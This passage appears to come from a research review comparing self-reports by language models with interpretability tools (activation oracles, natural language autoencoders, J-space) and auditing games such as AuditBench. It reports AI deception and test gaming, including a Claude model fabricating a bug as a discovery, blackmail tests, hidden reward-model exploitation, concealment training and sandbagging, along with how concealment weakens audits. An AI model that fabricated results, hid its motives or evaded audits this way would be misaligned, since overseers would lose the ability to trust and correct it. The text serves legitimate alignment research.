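Self-prediction also worked poorly on the questions an investigator would most want to ask. The models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, perhaps because they couldn't work out such a long answer in one pass. Llama predicted with 74.5 per cent accuracy whether it would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5 per cent accuracy. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that for the simple tasks, an investigator can just run the model to see what it would do.

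### Training better self-reports

Lindsey describes an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training improved their reports. These reports are closer to what Belinda Li wants than finding an altered sentence, because they concern the reasons for a decision. The researchers could grade the reports only because they had chosen the weights. To grade reports about ordinary decisions, they would need something like the interpretability experiments Li proposes.

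Macar and colleagues tried a much smaller change. They trained a single list of numbers to add to Gemma3-27B's activations and left its weights unchanged. On concepts not used in training, this raised detection by 75 points and detection with correct naming by 55 points, without more false alarms. One list of numbers can hardly contain the names of all these concepts, so the model must already have had most of what it needed to report them.

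It is less clear whether such gains carry over to other kinds of self-report. After Llama 1B learned to find altered sentences, its score on the question about injection strength rose from 30.2 to 52.2 per cent with the training method that worked best for that question. Hahami and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned something general, but guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Binder and colleagues' training improved self-prediction on new prompts but did not clearly improve results on tests of sandbagging or of coordination between copies of a model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* presents a more optimistic view of improvement outside the training data, but none of these results shows that practice with harmless facts would help a model report a hidden goal.

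### What a model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (July 2026), offers an explanation of why models can report some of their states and not others. The Jacobian lens gives every token in the vocabulary, such as "soccer", a direction that represents the model's general readiness to say it. The researchers define an activation's J-space component as the part that a few of these directions can account for.

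The researchers took the patterns for many concepts, made in the same way as Lindsey's, and split each into its J-space component and the rest. The J-space component made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another inside the model. Swapping only the J-space components put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest, even though they had scaled both changes to the same size. Concept injection gave a similar result, so a model may fail to report an injected concept because too little of it is in J-space.

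Gurnee and colleagues chose the directions for their effect on what the model says, so an effect on its reports is expected. More surprisingly, the model also uses them in reasoning. To complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, it has to identify the animal without writing its name. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer for the swapped-in concept in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

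This is good evidence that a reading tool can reveal a step the model uses but doesn't write down. The lens also showed the intermediate results 21 and 42 when Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. These calculations are much shorter than the maths problems that newer models solve without writing out the steps, and longer ones might be harder to follow with a tool that only produces single tokens.

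Other information affects what the model does without passing through J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of similar length, it started each new line in about the right place. It must have tracked the length somehow, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't change where the lines ended. When the researchers asked the model how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

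The model could therefore report the length when asked, even though it had used that length in a form it could less easily report while writing. The question brought the information into J-space. This makes asking more powerful, because a model can report facts it would not otherwise have represented in words. But an accurate answer may not describe what the model was doing before the question. Asking Claude after the blackmail test whether it had suspected a test raises a similar problem.

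Reading and asking overlap most on the contents of J-space, much of which a candid model could report and the lens can also find. Access to a model's internals is still useful when the model has already put the content into words, because researchers can change an activation and see what happens. In the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 wrote in 71 per cent of runs that the scenario looked like a test, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After Gurnee and colleagues removed words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its J-space, it wrote this in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 per cent. The change showed that the suspicion was helping to prevent blackmail, which neither asking nor reading alone could have shown.

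The two methods differ more on processing outside J-space. Asking may recover a fact the model used, but both asking and the Jacobian lens are less likely to recover how the model used it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that if training reinforced a harmful behaviour until it became automatic, the behaviour might not show up in J-space either.

It is unclear how J-space changes with model size. Larger models were generally better at holding a concept in J-space when told to think about it while copying an unrelated sentence, which suggests that they may have more control over its contents. More capable models might do more of their silent reasoning in J-space, making that reasoning easier to report, or they might do more tasks automatically, making those tasks harder to report.

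### Self-knowledge and honesty

A model can be ready to say something without saying it. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues began Sonnet 4.5's reply with a choice it had previously rejected, such as lower food costs over animal welfare. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in its J-space, yet the model argued for the rejected choice in 88 per cent of cases and never argued for the one it preferred. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some code, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" and then "fake" before the model had written anything about deception.

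An experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 separates honesty from self-knowledge more directly. The researchers gave it transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a bug and made one up, then asked it to write a progress report as the agent. The transcripts contained all the information it needed to admit what had happened. A grader scored its reports from 0 for a full admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real, and the average was 0.25. After the researchers trained the model to write about honesty and other principles when someone interrupted its work, the average fell to 0.07, even though nobody interrupted it during the test. In the invented example's terms, the training raised *h* without changing the facts available to the model. Different training could presumably lower *h* just as easily.

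Better self-knowledge could also help a model hide goals that differ from its developers'. Lindsey suggests that interpretability researchers may then have to spend less time studying how models work and more time building "lie detectors" to check what models report about themselves.

It might also weaken questioning methods that rely on prefilling the model's reply. When Lindsey prefilled Opus 4.1's reply with an unrelated word such as "bread", the model usually said the word was an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into its activations before the word appeared, it tended to accept the word as its own. So the model was checking the word against what it had been preparing to say. A model that is better at recognising words it didn't choose may be less likely to continue a prefilled reply and reveal a secret.

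## Do reading tools improve along with the models they read?

If more capable models describe themselves better, reading their internals can keep its advantage only if the reading tools improve too. Activation verbalizers might improve almost automatically. A verbalizer usually starts as a copy of its target, so a developer who trains a more capable model also gets a verbalizer that knows more, writes better and already uses the same internal representations. A linear probe doesn't improve this way, because it remains a weighted sum of activations however capable its target becomes.

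But activations may get harder to describe as models improve. A more capable model probably represents more in each one, so a description of a few hundred words has to leave more out. A more knowledgeable verbalizer may also score higher only because it guesses better.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues trained activation oracles for four models: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. For the open models they used about a million training examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle received activations from a passage and had to predict the words that came before or after. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. The other 64,000 were questions about the instructions a model was following, such as what tone it had to adopt. The researchers could take the correct answers from the text without knowing what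 the model was "thinking", so the training included no examples of hidden motives.

The oracle's prompt contains a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, followed by the researcher's question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers change its own activation *h* at each placeholder by adding the target's activation *v*:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

The bars denote a vector's magnitude. The formula rescales *v* to the magnitude of *h*, so activations from any layer arrive at the same strength. When the researchers replaced *h* instead of adding to it, the activations at the placeholders grew up to 100,000 times larger during training.

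The oracles were tested on the secret-keeping models that Cywiński and colleagues had built. Each oracle had learned only from the original model, before that model was trained to keep a secret, so the secret could not have been in the oracle's weights. On the Taboo game, an oracle named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box tool. On a task where the model secretly followed an encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59 per cent and the best earlier white-box tool scored 52 per cent.

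Another test came closer to comparing models by size. The researchers trained each model on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave it only a name, as in "My name is Maria Silva". The oracle had to use the model's activations on that prompt to answer questions such as what Maria's favourite food was. Accuracy was about 14 per cent for the open models, which range from 8 to 70 billion weights, and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. But when training the Haiku oracle, the researchers adjusted all of its weights instead of adding a small set of new ones, inserted activations by a different method and took them from only one layer. Haiku may also have learned the biographies differently. The results therefore don't show that oracles improve with the target's size or capability.

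The open models correctly answered more than 80 per cent of the same questions when asked directly. They had no reason to hide the answers, and reading their internals was much less accurate than asking them. But when the researchers rephrased the questions as yes-or-no questions, the models' accuracy fell to about 55 per cent, close to chance, and the Llama and Qwen oracles did better than the models they were reading. An oracle can apparently use information that its target fails to use when a question takes an unfamiliar form.

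### What better training fixed

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) describes an oracle that gave made-up numbers when it had to predict a model's answer to an arithmetic problem. The oracle was also barely better than chance at predicting whether a model was about to answer A or B.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix two of these problems, invented details and vague answers. Their most effective change was to the question-and-answer data. A language model split a chain of thought in two and wrote a question about the second part, which the oracle had to answer from activations in the first. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part alone, so that the oracle would have to learn what the target was preparing to do. They also fed the oracle five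 neighbouring layers at once, trained it on text the target had written, and inserted the activations more strongly.

On AObench, a new set of tests where guessing scores zero, these changes raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. Its score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8 to 84.6 per cent. The target model was Qwen3-8B throughout, so none of the improvement came from reading a better model.

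Bauer and colleagues consider the gains in capability marginal, although the oracle became more pleasant to use. Its answers still often contain invented details. When they trained it on narrow tasks, it matched linear probes but never clearly beat them, and in many settings a researcher could learn the same thing by reading the chain of thought.

It is also hard to tell whether an oracle reads a model's thoughts or only reconstructs the text from the activations and answers based on that. Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the text instead of the activations, and it did about as well as the oracle, but they ran this check early in the project and don't regard it as strong evidence.

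Some of the earlier failures were problems of measurement. On one test of whether a model was flattering its user, the original oracle was right half the time, no better than guessing, because it nearly always answered "no". But it tended to give "yes" a higher score when the correct answer was yes than when it was no. Ranking the cases by that score earned 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

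Repeating a question can also help filter out guesses. On the Taboo game, single answers from an oracle were right 46.6 per cent of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3 per cent, but left only 19.4 per cent of the cases.

### How an NLA learns to describe activations

An oracle's training depends on questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder doesn't need them, because its training checks whether its description of an activation contains enough information to rebuild that activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with three copies of a language model. One is the target and doesn't change. The second becomes the verbalizer, which receives an activation *h* in place of one word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The third becomes the reconstructor, which reads only those paragraphs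 and produces a new list of numbers, *ĥ*. The researchers cut the reconstructor off at the layer *h* came from, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word, so the researchers begin with supervised training. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would be thinking about at the cut. The verbalizer learns to produce this list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. Opus isn't given the activation, so its lists are guesses based on the text, and the verbalizer begins by learning to write what a well-informed reader would expect to find.

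In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that gave the closest reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations more accurately from them. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier style. In early runs without the supervised stage, some verbalizers began writing garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

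Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the quality of the reconstructions as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

The numerator is the reconstruction error, and the denominator is the total variance, which is the error from always guessing the average activation, *h̄*. Suppose there are only two activations, (2, 6) and (6, 2). Their average is (4, 4), and the squared distance from each to the average is 2² + 2² = 8. If the NLA rebuilds them as (3, 5) and (5, 3), the squared error for each is 1² + 1² = 2, so the FVE is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The FVE would be 0 if the NLA always guessed the average and 1 if it rebuilt both activations perfectly.

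Supervised training alone usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. Further gains take more and more training, because each doubling of the number of training steps raises FVE by about the same amount.

A high FVE doesn't guarantee a useful description, since an NLA could also score well by quoting the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text and no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on Qwen3-8B. That is within the range Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report for their NLAs, although they studied different models.

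There is better evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", and the NLA's description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the description from a rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activations. Claude then stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The change worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines, but it probably wouldn't have worked at all if the description were unrelated to Claude's plan.

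### From Haiku to Opus

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6. They tested whether the NLAs' descriptions revealed information that the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation hinted at it. All three NLAs improved during training. The Opus NLA did best on four of the five tests, even though its FVE was lower than the other two's throughout.

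We would expect this result if a more capable target model led to a better describer. But the researchers chose the settings and training budget for each model separately, and they warn against treating the three NLAs as a controlled comparison of scale. The models also differ in many ways besides capability. The tests may also reward good guessing, since a language model that read the original text would probably score highly on all of them. Opus might therefore have done better by inferring more from the same clues.

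The Opus NLA's lower FVE doesn't necessarily make it a worse reader. FVE is relative to how much a model's activations vary, and Opus may represent more details that are irrelevant to the tests. FVE is therefore more useful for tracking one NLA through its training than for comparing NLAs of different models.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) offers a more controlled comparison because its method lets one model read another. A small trained network, called an adapter, translates the target's activations into a form that the describing model, or decoder, can use. The researchers could therefore change either model while keeping the other fixed. The decoder answered questions about short texts that only the target had seen, and the scores below measure how close its answers were in meaning to the correct ones.

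| Target | Decoder | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.323 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.369 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.368 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.388 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.354 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion weights | Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.355 |
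| Yi 1.5, 34 billion weights | Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.377 |

A larger decoder mostly helped, though the one with 8 billion weights scored no better on this measure than the one with 4 billion. The size of the target model mattered less. The two Gemma models were almost equally easy to read, although one was three times as large as the other, and the Llama model was easier to read than either. The largest target was the easiest to read, but it came from a different family.

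These results suggest that reading tools will improve as the models they're built from improve, and they give no evidence that larger targets are harder to read. But the questions were about the content of short texts, not about plans or motives. The larger decoders may also have scored well partly because they guess better, since the comparison doesn't subtract what each decoder could have answered without any activations.

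Using a copy of the target as the decoder gave only a small advantage. The Llama model scored 0.379 when reading its own activations, compared with 0.369 for the smaller Qwen decoder. A decoder smaller than the target also saves money. An auditor could therefore use a strong model from another family, and the tool's quality would then depend on the best decoder available rather than on how well the target writes.

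An auditor may not need a new tool for every version of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that natural language autoencoders for four models still worked after the models they read were trained a little further. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest of the four. If that pattern held for other models, tools for large models would need retraining more often, but one model is too little evidence to show that it does.

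### More training and less room

Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model has but can't report. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, essays and extracts from old books, and asked it for the blogger's age group, the essay writer's native language or the period of the book. They then gave it an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations from the same texts. For almost all of the 32 question wordings, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the texts.

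Claude Opus 4.8, working from the texts alone, was much more accurate than Qwen, which left less for an NLA to add on these questions. This fits the argument that the advantage shrinks because a capable model can state what a weaker one represents but can't report. But the result applies only to questions chosen because a small model couldn't answer them. Opus may have other knowledge that it can't report, and Bazzani and Mossing recommend looking for new questions of this kind when testing a stronger model.

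They also found that longer training doesn't always make an NLA more useful. Over 12 training runs, every test score rose during the first 100 steps, and recovery of secret words in the Taboo game kept improving for most of the remaining 400. But the NLAs became worse at identifying the period of a book and at describing how Qwen solved maths problems when it didn't write out its working, even though their reconstructions were still improving. Training rewards only what helps to rebuild the activation, so an NLA can drop a detail that would interest an auditor in favour of one that helps the reconstructor more.

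Some scores hardly changed. In one test, Qwen answered a multiple-choice question wrongly after seeing a mark beside the wrong option, and the NLA had to reveal whether the mark had caused the mistake. Neither longer training nor a better design helped. Activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt, which would also fit the poor results for reading tools in *Would this change your answer?*. If so, a more capable decoder would not help either.

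Other limits came from the design. The original NLA reads one layer at one token, and for some models the secret word was easier to find in earlier layers. A version that read 28 layers recovered the word more often, so reading many layers may also help find reasoning that a model spreads over several of them.

Describing long transcripts also takes a lot of compute. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical, and capable models working as agents produce very long transcripts. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This worked well for a model that had invented a fact, because signs of the invention appeared throughout the stretch. It worked badly for the secret word, which showed up mainly at the start of the reply, so averaging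 diluted it.

### Suspicions that Claude did not write down

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for evaluation awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 did not put in writing. They took transcripts from 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. From each transcript they picked 50 random tokens in Claude's responses, had the NLA describe the activation at each, and asked another language model whether the description showed that Claude recognised it was being tested. They flagged a transcript if at least one description did. A separate grader looked for suspicions of being tested in Claude's own text.

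The NLA flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic reports rates of 16 per cent for a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, 26 per cent for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1 per cent for real conversations on Claude.ai.

The researchers checked the method by comparing evaluations with real use, making prompts more realistic, and changing the activations directly. The rate moved as expected each time, although several changes in the 11 rewritten evaluations were small enough to be due to chance. Changing the activations worked in all six evaluations they tried, including some where Claude had written nothing about a test.

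The direction of the percentages matters much more than their exact values. One description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript, so a small error rate can add up. If the NLA and grader wrongly found a suspicion in 1 of every 1,000 descriptions, independently, they would flag about 5 per cent of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049). The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of staff using Claude for coding. The mistake was understandable because both were conversations about designing evaluations.

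The method can also miss a suspicion, as it did in the blackmail test, where Claude's text revealed more than the NLA. If a suspicion takes up 1 per cent of a long response, 50 random tokens have about a 40 per cent chance of including any of it. Choosing tokens more carefully would improve those odds, but it wouldn't help where the NLA read tokens right beside a written suspicion and still omitted it.

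The word "awareness" also covers recognising a benchmark, as well as suspecting a trap. On SWE-bench, the descriptions sometimes named the benchmark. A model that recognises a familiar type of coding problem isn't necessarily behaving better because someone is watching, so the 26 per cent on that benchmark is less worrying than the same figure would be on a test of honesty.

### Looking for a hidden motive

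The same researchers also tested whether an NLA could help an auditing agent find out why a model misbehaved. The target was the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits flaws in reward models and conceals it. It had been trained on documents about a fictitious study listing 52 such flaws, then trained to exploit 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the target and use various tools. The auditor succeeded if it discovered that the target knew its habits exploited reward models.

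Anthropic reports that an auditor without access to the target's training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor asked the target for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it and found an NLA description that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models. SAEs could reveal a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected it to the target's other habits.

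The auditor still failed at least 85 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had helped it by training the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned particular habits but not the motive behind them. An auditor investigating an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditor found. It also added nothing when the auditor could search the part of the training data that contained the fictitious study, because a search for "reward model" found the documents almost immediately. An NLA is more useful when no such documents exist or the auditor can't see them.

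### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. The description of the rabbit poem, for example, quoted lines that weren't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many descriptions against the original texts and found that statements about the general theme were more often accurate than names or quotations. False statements were usually still related to the text. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, although the reconstructions kept improving.

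Activation oracles have a similar problem, and the researcher's question can make it worse by suggesting an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, and it made up an explanation about memorable brand names. Simple rewordings of a question could change an oracle's test score by 10 percentage points.

An NLA's training does little to remove plausible mistakes. Suppose a text is about a Korean dynasty and the verbalizer names the wrong Korean king. The reconstructor will still produce an activation about Korean royal history, which is probably close to the original, so the verbalizer loses little reward. It would lose more by naming a king from another continent. Training therefore discourages obvious mistakes more than subtle ones.

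Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how well an NLA's reconstructor could distinguish true descriptions from false ones. It ranked the correct description above a description of a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a fluent description of the same conversation with one false claim, it ranked the correct one higher only 60.2 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and with just 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, the reconstructor may have done little better than guessing.

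A human reader would normally be worse placed than the reconstructor, because the test compared the reconstructor's output with the original activation, which a person can't interpret. The false claims were also about the content of the conversation, so anyone with the transcript could check them, but a transcript can't settle whether a description is right that Claude suspects it is being tested. Denamganaï suggests training NLAs to distinguish true descriptions from closely matched false ones, which the present method doesn't train them to do.

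Šekrst and Geld (2026) object more generally, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. In the same way, someone at a party who asks for "the surgeon by the window" may be shown to the right guest even if that guest is a dentist.

Auditors can reduce the risk by looking for claims that recur. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in descriptions of nearby tokens. Deleting a true claim also tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Neither check is enough on its own, because a verbalizer could make the same plausible guess at every token, and the difference in reconstruction was too noisy to settle individual cases.

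Bazzani and Mossing instead changed the training, using a language model to judge the NLA's statements about the text, rewarding true ones and penalizing false ones. When they did this throughout training, the NLA learned to avoid mistakes by being vague. Doing it only for fifty steps at the end made its statements about the text more accurate without much loss elsewhere. But the judge could not check statements about what the model being read was thinking, so people who find an NLA reliable about the text may trust it too much about the model's motives.

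### Is the description a kind of self-report?

A verbalizer copied from its target shares the target's knowledge and many of its habits, so its description resembles a self-report. Šekrst and Geld compare this description to human introspection, where people's explanations of their own behaviour can differ from its real causes. They see the same problem in the chain of thought, because in both cases training produces text to accompany a process, and people read that text as a report on the process.

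A verbalizer reads a single activation instead of the whole conversation, and it isn't rewarded in training for pleasing users, so it doesn't necessarily share the target model's evasions.

How much a description resembles a self-report depends on where its information comes from. In the audit of the model with the hidden motive, some of the information may have come from the verbalizer's copied weights. In the Taboo game, the secret word existed only in the target, so an oracle that named it more often than chance must have got it from the activations.

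An auditor can use this difference to check a description from a decoder copied from the target. She can have a second decoder describe the same activation, either one from another model family or one copied from the target before the suspicious training. If the second decoder also mentions the motive, the first decoder's own knowledge is probably not the explanation. If only the first mentions it, she has a lead, but should treat it much as she would treat a confession from the model. Even if both mention it, the motive could still be a shared guess, because both decoders could recover the same text and draw the same conclusion from it.

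## Which finds more in direct comparisons?

Even a good tool for reading a model's internals is of little use if an investigator could learn the same things by asking the model. Researchers usually compare the two methods with auditing games, in which they plant a secret or a habit in a model and see who can find it. The early games differed on which method worked better.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two games from 2025. In one, Marks and colleagues gave four teams of people a model with a hidden aim of exploiting reward models, and three teams found the aim. SAE features were among the things that helped, according to Szablewski and colleagues. In the other, Jordan Taylor and colleagues trained models to underperform on purpose, and black-box access was not enough to identify those models.

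Cywiński and colleagues got the opposite result with their secret-keeping models. They gave a small language model one exchange with the target and the output of one method, and had it guess the secret. It scored over 90 per cent on the user's gender and on the encoded instruction when the method was prefilling the target's reply or having the target write the user's lines. The logit lens and SAEs helped too, but less. No method worked well on the Taboo word when the prompts demanded the secret outright. A model can refuse such a demand without using the secret, so its activations at that moment may contain nothing about the secret.

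The auditors in that study had 4 or 8 billion weights and were always smaller than their targets. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a capable model or a person might have uncovered the secrets just by talking to the target for longer.

### AuditBench

AuditBench is a much larger test, for which Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some fake solutions to impossible coding problems by hard-coding the answers the tests expect.

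The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half the models on conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it.

Many of these target models confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, again in two ways. They collected confessions from a model playing PRISM-4 and had another model rewrite them to remove the admissions. The weaker training had the targets imitate the rewritten answers. The stronger training also penalised the original confessions and made the targets confess less often.

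The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to list ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

Plain chat succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. Prefilling, writing the user's lines and continuing raw text without a chat format made almost no difference, partly because the investigator used them badly. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the target continue raw text, it never did. The researchers then added "scaffolding", in which another model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time for the same three techniques and returned all the results. Success rose to 51.6 per cent with prefilling, 53.2 per cent with the user's lines and 58.0 per cent with raw text.

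The five white-box tools were SAEs, a logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Steering adds a list of numbers to a model's activations to change what it writes, for example to make it more honest. Whether these tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model.

| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change from adding a white-box tool to chat |
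|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points (from 40.2 to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

These figures are uplifts over plain chat, which was far from the best way of asking. On document-trained models, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs after the weaker concealment training and 82.6 per cent after the stronger. No investigator had both a white-box tool and a scaffolded black-box one, so AuditBench doesn't show how much reading a model's internals helps an investigator who already asks well.

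Some models argued against AI regulation when a user brought up specific legislation. With one of these models, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using plain chat and in 8 using chat with SAEs. The SAE features pointed to regulation and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. But scaffolded prefilling, which does not read the model's internals, found the same behaviour in 15 runs, so the SAE result is not clear evidence that reading has an advantage. Zhong and colleagues warned about this elicitation confounder in *Pando*.

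Activation oracles did almost as well, succeeding in 14 of 16 runs, so reading can sometimes nearly match the best questioning. But no white-box tool helped with models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the investigator had one of these models write the user's side of conversations, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

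The best black-box tool, which has the model continue raw text, was weak on the conversation-trained models. Its overall score implies a success rate of only about 31 per cent on them, since the four groups of models were equal in size. Continuing raw text works well on a model that learned its behaviour from documents, because the model may reproduce something like those documents. On conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment training, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

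### Does concealment favour reading?

In AuditBench, reading a model's internals added less as concealment improved, contrary to what the case for a growing advantage implies. On document-trained models, stronger concealment training turned an average gain of 6.7 points into a loss of 3.5.

This is weaker evidence against the argument than it seems, partly because the concealment training did little to make plain chat less effective. The published averages imply that chat succeeded in about 37 per cent of runs after the weaker training and 34 per cent after the stronger. An investigator can catch a model that flatters everyone by noticing the flattery, without getting it to confess. The training suppressed admissions but had to leave the behaviour in place, so it was a poor imitation of a model that behaves well whenever it suspects an audit.

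The average for white-box tools also includes steering towards honesty, which lowered success to 22.3 per cent across the benchmark. Steering often made models admit to misconduct they hadn't been trained for, and the investigator followed these false leads. If it did about equally badly in the three groups for which Sheshadri and colleagues give no separate figure, the other four tools were only about 1 point worse than chat after the stronger concealment training. On the document-trained models with weaker concealment, those four tools would have averaged about 51 per cent, 11 points better than chat. Steering may therefore account for most of the white-box tools' loss under stronger concealment, but the other four still lost their advantage over chat.

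It isn't clear why it disappeared. The SAEs, logit lens and activation oracles read activations from 50 fixed, general questions. A model better trained to deflect such questions might do so without representing the hidden behaviour at all, as seems to have happened with the Taboo word. In that case, training aimed only at the model's words, and not at defeating the tools, would also have changed what the tools could read. Reading activations while the model was showing the behaviour might have worked better.

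Another possibility is that the tools still found evidence but the investigator couldn't use it, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For a model that wrote test answers into its code, the SAEs produced features about the input and output formats of programming competitions. This was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The investigator also had to turn each hint into a specific guess, usually by questioning the target further, and better concealment could make that step harder. The gap affected black-box evidence too. When given written summaries of a model becoming more and more enthusiastic, the investigator mistook the habit for flattery.

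In *Pando*, by contrast, the best gradient method remained about as useful when the models gave misleading explanations. The models had to use the hidden rule in every decision the investigator examined, so the relevant computation was always present. Concealment may favour reading over asking when an investigator can examine the model while it uses what it is hiding, but not when she can read its activations only while it deflects her questions.

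### Traces of narrow training

Planted behaviours can also be unusually easy to read. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after researchers trained them on a narrow topic. They ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts, took the activations at each of the first five tokens, and averaged the difference:

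*δ̄* = average of (*h*_after − *h*_before)

When the researchers translated the average into tokens for a model trained on false facts about baking, the top results included "Culinary" and "masterful", even though the web texts had nothing to do with the training topic. They also added the average to the models' activations while the models generated text. With the average added, a model trained to express a love of cats was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and its response included "a cozy cat coffee".

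The researchers gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. When it could also ask each model five questions, GPT-5 identified the broad aim for 91 per cent of them. With 50 questions but no results, it did so for 39 per cent. The gap was proportionally wider for details. GPT-5's answers scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30 per cent of the models with the results, compared with 1 per cent without them.

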